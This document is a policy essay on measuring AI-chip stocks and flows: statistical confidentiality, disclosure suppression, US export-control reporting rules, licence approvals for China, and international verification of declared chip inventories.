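Suppose a data centre in Texas tells a statistical agency that it removed 1,500 H200s last year and sold them to a buyer in Hong Kong. That answer may be evidence of a crime. But the 2002 act forbids the agency to use it for law enforcement or regulation, and a statistician who passed it to the Bureau of Industry and Security would commit a felony. The agency would add the 1,500 chips to its total for removals, and nobody would investigate the sale.

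The law is this strict because enforcement agencies have tried to use companies' answers to statistical surveys before. In 1961 the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand a paper company's own file copies of its census forms. Congress protected those copies the next year. In 1991 the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that EIA had to hand over identifiable company figures for antitrust work. The 2002 act now prevents this for surveys that carry the confidentiality pledge. These cases matter for AI chips because EIA has proposed a survey of data centres. EIA doesn't give the pledge for everything it collects, and it publishes utilities' answers to Form 861 by name.

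The pledge probably deprives investigators of very little evidence, since smugglers are unlikely to report their crimes on a government form. It matters more to honest companies that could be harmed if a competitor or a regulator saw their figures. Texas data-centre developers, for instance, answered their grid operator's questions for nearly every project but agreed to publication for only six.

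Information can legally pass from enforcement to statistics, as it does in American trade figures. Exporters file the details of most shipments in the Automated Export System, and the Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that each filing takes about three minutes. The disadvantage is that some exporters describe AI servers as "computer components" because they know an enforcement officer may read the declaration.

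A government could use both approaches, requiring enforceable reports on controlled exports and running a survey of domestic chip stocks and chip-hours under a pledge of confidentiality. Statisticians could then compare the two in private. If an enforcement registry listed 100,000 chips at a group of sites and the same sites reported 94,000 in the survey, the statistical office could publish the 6% gap without naming a site. Investigators would then know the registry was worth checking, but they would have to find the missing chips themselves.

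### When a total gives a company away

A statistical office can break its promise of confidentiality by publishing only a total. Suppose three companies sell 80,000, 15,000 and 5,000 accelerators in a country in one month. If the office publishes the total of 100,000, the second company can subtract its own sales and learn that its two competitors sold 85,000. If it takes that figure as an estimate of the largest company's sales, it will be only 5,000 chips, or about 6%, too high.

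Disclosure suppression means withholding a figure like this. Many offices use a test that compares the smaller companies' sales with a percentage of the largest company's. With 15% as the percentage, the test is:

**publish only if total − largest − second largest ≥ 15% × largest**

Here the remainder is 5,000 and 15% of 80,000 is 12,000, so the office withholds the total. It could publish the total if the third company had sold at least 12,000. Offices usually keep their percentage secret because a company that knew the percentage could make a better guess.

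Withholding one number may not be enough. If the office also publishes 150,000 for a neighbouring country and 250,000 for the two together, anyone can subtract to find the missing 100,000. The office therefore has to withhold a second figure and check later releases for the same problem, as the cotton survey's annual totals show.

Some concentrated markets pass the test. By Epoch AI's central estimates, the five leading AI developers use 2.8 million H100e of computing capacity when the two largest, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are excluded. That is far more than 15 per cent of OpenAI's capacity, about 260,000 H100e, so a total for the five would pass easily. South Korea's output of high-bandwidth memory would always fail, because only two companies make it there, leaving no remainder. A world total would include the third supplier, Micron, and might pass. Pooling figures across countries can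 therefore make it possible to publish a statistic that no single country could.

The simplest remedy is to ask the dominant company for permission, and companies do sometimes give it. Failing that, an office has several ways to blur the figure:

- **Delay** reduces the commercial value of a number, but the statistical pledge has no expiry date, so an old total that fails the test still can't come out. Delay also makes the series less useful. If capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the current total is 27% higher than a three-month-old figure and 61% higher than a six-month-old one.
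- **Ranges** protect companies better. If the office says only that sales were between 75,000 and 150,000, the second company learns that its competitors sold between 60,000 and 135,000, which it probably knew. But sales could nearly double without leaving the range, and a move into the next range would reveal that the total was close to 150,000.
- **An index** shows growth without the level. If sales rise from 100,000 to 130,000, the office publishes 130. A competitor who believes that the two smaller companies' sales were flat can work out that the largest company's rose by 37.5%. The level also stays hidden only until somebody reveals the figure for one month, as Jensen Huang did when he gave Nvidia's cumulative shipments in late 2025.

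For most purposes, a quarterly total that combines several companies' chips would be more useful than a monthly range for each chip model. A grid planner can work with a total for a broad category of chips, but not with a figure that might be off by a factor of two.

### The case against publishing

Trade secrecy is a reasonable objection to some chip statistics. A cloud company that knew how many unsold accelerators Nvidia had in its warehouses could judge when to press for a lower price. Competitors could learn about a new model months before its launch from monthly figures on chip packaging. A national total for installed chips avoids both problems because it reveals little about any one seller.

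Security is a stronger reason to keep data on individual sites secret. In the Federal Register, the Bureau described the information it planned to collect on AI models and large computing clusters as extremely sensitive, and asked the public how it should store the data. A list of clusters' locations and capacities would help foreign militaries choose targets and criminals choose networks to attack. Publishing the share of chips that inspectors fail to find would also help smugglers if the figures were published with the route those chips took.

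Officials tend to understate the burden on companies. The January 2026 rule on sales to China requires evidence about American supply and foundry capacity as well as customers' security, but the Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that an application takes 29.7 minutes. It expects 100 more applications a year and estimates 28.3 hours of extra work, although at 29.7 minutes each they would take almost 50 hours. The true figure is surely higher than either. A monthly form would still be a small burden for the half-dozen main designers, but a much heavier one for thousands of small resellers.

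### The proposed reports on large clusters

The United States came close to collecting regular data on its largest AI data centres. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report it, including its location and total computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security began with a compulsory survey under the Defense Production Act, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop powerful AI models.

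In September 2024 the Bureau proposed to make the reports quarterly, with each covering the past quarter and plans for the next six months. A company with something to report would notify the Bureau, which would send more detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to reply. A company that fell below the threshold would have to keep reporting until it had confirmed seven times that nothing had changed. The plans would have been especially useful, because sales and customs figures cover only the past and power companies need to know what is planned.

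According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), the proposal covered clusters that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second and whose machines exchanged data at 300 gigabits a second or faster. A cluster would need about 50,500 H100s to reach that threshold in 8-bit operations, or twice as many in 16-bit operations. The reports would have covered xAI's Colossus, with its 200,000 chips, but a company with ten separate clusters of 40,000 H100s could have left out all 400,000. The government would therefore have had a good picture of the largest sites but a poor estimate of the national stock.

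President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the Bureau had issued a final rule, and the quarterly reports never began. The Defense Production Act didn't depend on that order, so while the act remains in force, the Bureau could send data centres another compulsory survey without new powers from Congress.

### Licence files and the 879,000 approved chips

The January 2026 rule gives the Bureau better figures on some chips than any outside analyst has. An exporter must state its American shipments of a model, and its sales to China and Macau are limited to half that number. It must also state the chip's memory capacity, bandwidth and peak power consumption. A statistician could use these details to convert the chips in a licence file into H100e or estimate how much electricity they would use. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample before each shipment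 leaves, which would be a convenient time to record serial numbers.

Some of this information became public in November 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee revealed that the Commerce Department had approved the shipment of 879,000 Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026 (The Straits Times, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). That was about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips companies had asked to ship. The committee named four buyers, all of them on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military backing.

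| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 17% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 5% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| Other buyers | 607,000 | 69% |

Few of the approved chips seem to have reached China. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that about ten companies had clearance to buy the H200 by May 2026 but had received none. In July a Commerce Department official, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. An analyst who counted the approvals as imports would have added at least 879,000 H100e to China's stock, about half of ChinaTalk's estimate for all the chips in the country.

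Readers could also use the release to infer a number that it doesn't contain. If the Bureau applied the 50% limit when it approved the licences, the two makers must have shipped at least 1.76 million H200s and MI325Xs to American customers. That inference is shaky, because some approvals came before the January rule and officials may apply the limit only when chips leave the country. Even so, an office that publishes one figure from a confidential file has to consider what readers could calculate from it.

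Congress obtained the data because the Export Control Reform Act gives its committees access to licensing files. It has released such data irregularly. In October 2021 the same committee published data on 301 licences worth almost $103 billion for suppliers to Huawei and the Chinese chip maker SMIC, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*. In March 2023 it released a table showing that officials approved 192 of 242 applications to supply blacklisted Chinese companies in the first quarter of 2022.

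The Bureau objected in 2021 that an "arbitrary snapshot in time" risked politicising licensing and couldn't show what the two companies had received. It was right about the second point, because licences generally last four years and companies leave many partly unused, as the Bureau explained in Al Arabiya's *US approved 192 licenses for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms early 2022* (2023). But this is a reason to publish more often and to include shipments. A quarterly table of applications, approvals and chips shipped, by model and destination, would leave politicians much less freedom to choose a convenient period.

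### Monthly reports under the November 2026 rule

The Bureau may already hold the data for an American monthly series on AI chip shipments. Under the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, shipments to companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt from the new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. The exemption applies only if the exporter files monthly reports, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

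Each report must name the parties and their ultimate parent companies, the destination and any other end users, according to The National Law Review. It must also state the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. Reports are due on the first business day of the following month, while the cotton survey takes about a month to produce its totals. The first reports would have been due on 1 December 2026, the day Malaysia's trade minister told Parliament that officials didn't know who was importing Nvidia's chips.

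The Bureau of Industry and Security has long required exporters to report on high-performance computers after shipping them to certain countries. The new reporting duty is broader. It also applies to companies that re-export chips or transfer them within a country, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip registry would need every owner to report lawful resales, and this rule already requires such reports for one group of transactions. But the National Law Review's list of required details doesn't include serial numbers, so the Bureau could use the reports to count chips but not to trace individual ones.

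The monthly reports cover only American buyers. For other buyers in the five countries, the Bureau will have licence applications, which show only what companies want to ship. It could fill the gap by making the same monthly report a condition of every licence. Adding up the quantities by model and country would then give a fairly complete count of new lawful shipments to those countries, apart from the few kinds of transaction that qualify for other exceptions.

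The rule should also produce the first official information about Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. Its licensing threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s, and counts only the capacity that customers from China and other countries under US arms embargoes can use. A site with 100,000 H100s that rents 500 to such customers would fall below it. Data centres that share work over a network are counted together, so an operator that rented these customers 2,000 H100s divided among four linked sites would need a licence. The 2024 proposal would have counted each cluster separately.

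Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Figures from their applications could replace the weakest number in ChinaTalk's estimate, the 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e that it thinks Chinese companies rent abroad. The applications won't cover computing for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos, because that computing is exempt if the company files an online report.

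American officials can't fine a Malaysian data centre for ignoring a survey, but the rule lets them get answers through exporters, who must obtain information about a data centre's checks on its customers. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough, the Bureau will presume that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A data centre that refuses to answer may therefore get no more chips, a far more serious penalty than a $500 fine.

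These duties may not survive a court challenge. The Bureau used to advise that its export rules didn't cover renting out computing capacity, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau had also supported a bill to extend its power to remote access, apparently assuming that it needed new legislation. If a court agreed that it did, the Bureau could lose the data on rented chips, but the licence requirement for shipping chips to the five countries has a firmer legal basis. The Bureau is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

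### What oil producers and consumers share

The US government could probably give Malaysia the list of buyers it has asked for, since the commerce secretary may release licensing information when doing so is in the national interest. That would settle one dispute but wouldn't create a regular exchange of information. The 42 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, already tell each other about some sensitive exports twice a year. But China, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore don't belong to it, and the American controls on AI chips aren't part of the group's common control list.

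Oil offers a more useful precedent. In 2001 six international organisations, including the International Energy Agency (IEA), which represents mainly oil-importing countries, and OPEC, the exporters' group, began collecting monthly figures that both importers and exporters could use. About 100 countries now complete the same short questionnaire for the project, since renamed the Joint Organisations Data Initiative. It covers production, trade, refinery use, demand and stocks, and anybody can download the results. Each figure has a colour showing how well it compares with other sources.

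The initiative succeeded partly because it began before the data were complete. It gave governments common definitions, published what they sent and showed where data were missing. A similar initiative for chips could begin with data on accelerators made, imported and exported, and add installed stock later. Reporting TPP as well as units from the start would prevent disputes about how many old chips equal one new one.

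Participation is voluntary, and the oil figures often have gaps where accurate data would be most valuable. China is the world's largest importer of crude oil but publishes no regular figure for its total stocks. Analysts estimate changes in those stocks by subtracting refinery use and exports from production and imports. They then check the result against satellite images, because many oil tanks have floating roofs whose shadows show how full they are. This check would not work for AI chips, because a warehouse looks the same from above whether it is full or empty.

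Governments can gain by misreporting figures that are used to enforce rules, as they can with oil. OPEC sets production limits for its members, who gain by reporting less than they pump. Its monthly report therefore gives two sets of production figures, one from governments and one from outside sources such as consultancies, and OPEC has mostly judged compliance by the outside figures. IEA members have an incentive to overstate their oil stocks, because most of them must hold enough to cover 90 days of net imports. A chip agreement that set limits would need outside estimates like Epoch AI's for the same reason, and the error in those estimates would restrict how tight the limits could be.

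### Declared stocks and the problem of completeness

Several proposals would require governments to tell each other how many AI chips they have, such as the international register that Sastry and colleagues discuss. A draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, goes further. It would require governments to monitor every group of chips above 16 H100e, which could fit in an ordinary office building. The threshold in the November 2026 rule is about 47 times as high.

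Inspectors can use random samples to check the chips on a declared list, but not to check whether the list is complete. Similarly, before the 1991 Gulf War, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors mainly examined the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, and they missed a large secret weapons programme. The agency later obtained wider access, including to undeclared sites, in countries that agreed to it.

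Chips are easier to monitor than uranium in one respect, because few companies can make them. Inspectors can therefore compare a government's declaration with a stock balance based on its suppliers' records.

Suppose a country with no chip factories declares 600,000 accelerators. Its foreign suppliers delivered 700,000, and it can document the export or destruction of 50,000. It should have 650,000, so it has to explain what happened to the 50,000 it didn't declare.

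Now suppose the country also makes accelerators, says it has made 200,000, and declares 800,000 in total. The expected stock is 850,000 and the gap is again 50,000. But if outsiders can estimate its output only to within 30%, true output could be anywhere from 140,000 to 260,000, and the real gap anywhere from zero to 110,000. Supplier records are therefore a good check on Malaysia but a poor one on China, unless inspectors can also monitor Chinese foundries or the memory and packaging that go into each chip.

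If chips were smuggled from Malaysia to China and both countries reported honestly, Malaysia would declare fewer chips than suppliers had delivered there, and China would declare more. The Chinese surplus would be the best available measure of diversion, much better than scaling up known cases using a guessed detection rate. But China's declaration would also help American investigators find the people who had supplied the chips, so China would be unlikely to declare the smuggled chips without an amnesty.

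Governments may also refuse to reveal where their computing power is. In 2019 Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a partial solution for nuclear weapons that would also suit chips. Each side lists its weapons, encrypts the list and gives the encrypted version to the other side. It then reveals the contents in stages, for instance only for the sites that inspectors choose to visit. The other side can detect any change made to the list after it was handed over, so a government can't alter its declaration to match an inspection. The method can't show that the original list was complete.

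Even good arrangements for sharing information depend on relations between governments. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia exchanged data on their nuclear forces twice a year, gave every missile a unique identifier and allowed up to 18 inspections each year. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

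### What each government would gain from a false figure

The United States has the most to gain from understating its stock under a limit, because it has about 72% of the computing power added since 2022. But a large understatement would be hard to sustain, because most of the chips belong to listed companies that tell investors about their spending, and Congress can publish figures that the executive branch has kept private, as it did with the licence data. Small distortions seem more likely. For example, the Commerce Department's low estimate of Huawei's output in 2025 suggested that export controls were working, though the estimate may have been low because it used a narrower definition.

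China has reason to overstate its total AI computing capacity, because a high figure demonstrates technological strength, and local officials may exaggerate new computing centres to please their superiors. It also has reason to understate the total, which would hide smuggled chips and stockpiles and strengthen Chinese companies' case for buying more from abroad. China published the official total without explaining how it was calculated, so the figure doesn't show which motive is stronger. China's customs records may be more trustworthy, since the imports they show are legal in China.

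Countries that import chips and may re-export them have a different problem, because a careful count could expose them to US penalties. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and stricter licensing. A government might decide not to look for missing chips because it fears the United States would punish it if it found, say, 20,000 of them. The United States could reduce that incentive by promising not to penalise a country for diversion that its own officials discover and report.

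Honest reporting can also help these countries. Indonesia's exports of semiconductor devices and integrated circuits rose from $1.5 billion in 2024 to about $4.1 billion in 2025, according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs*. The category is too broad to show whether any AI chips left the country, but an American official could find the increase suspicious. M Habib Abiyan Dzakwan, a researcher at the Centre for Strategic and International Studies in Jakarta, urged the government to find out how many AI chips Indonesia imports, which sectors use them and which data centres operate them. If the chips are still in the country, those figures would be Indonesia's best argument for easier access to more chips.

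Taiwan's records would be the most valuable check on everyone else's, because TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips. Taiwan has little reason to falsify its export figures, though it does have reason to protect TSMC's customers. A larger obstacle is that China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and opposes its membership in international bodies, so Taiwan might not be able to sign a chip agreement. Nuclear inspectors have worked around the same problem for decades by operating in Taiwan under an arrangement that involves the United States. A chip agreement could use a similar arrangement if China accepted Taiwan's figures as evidence.
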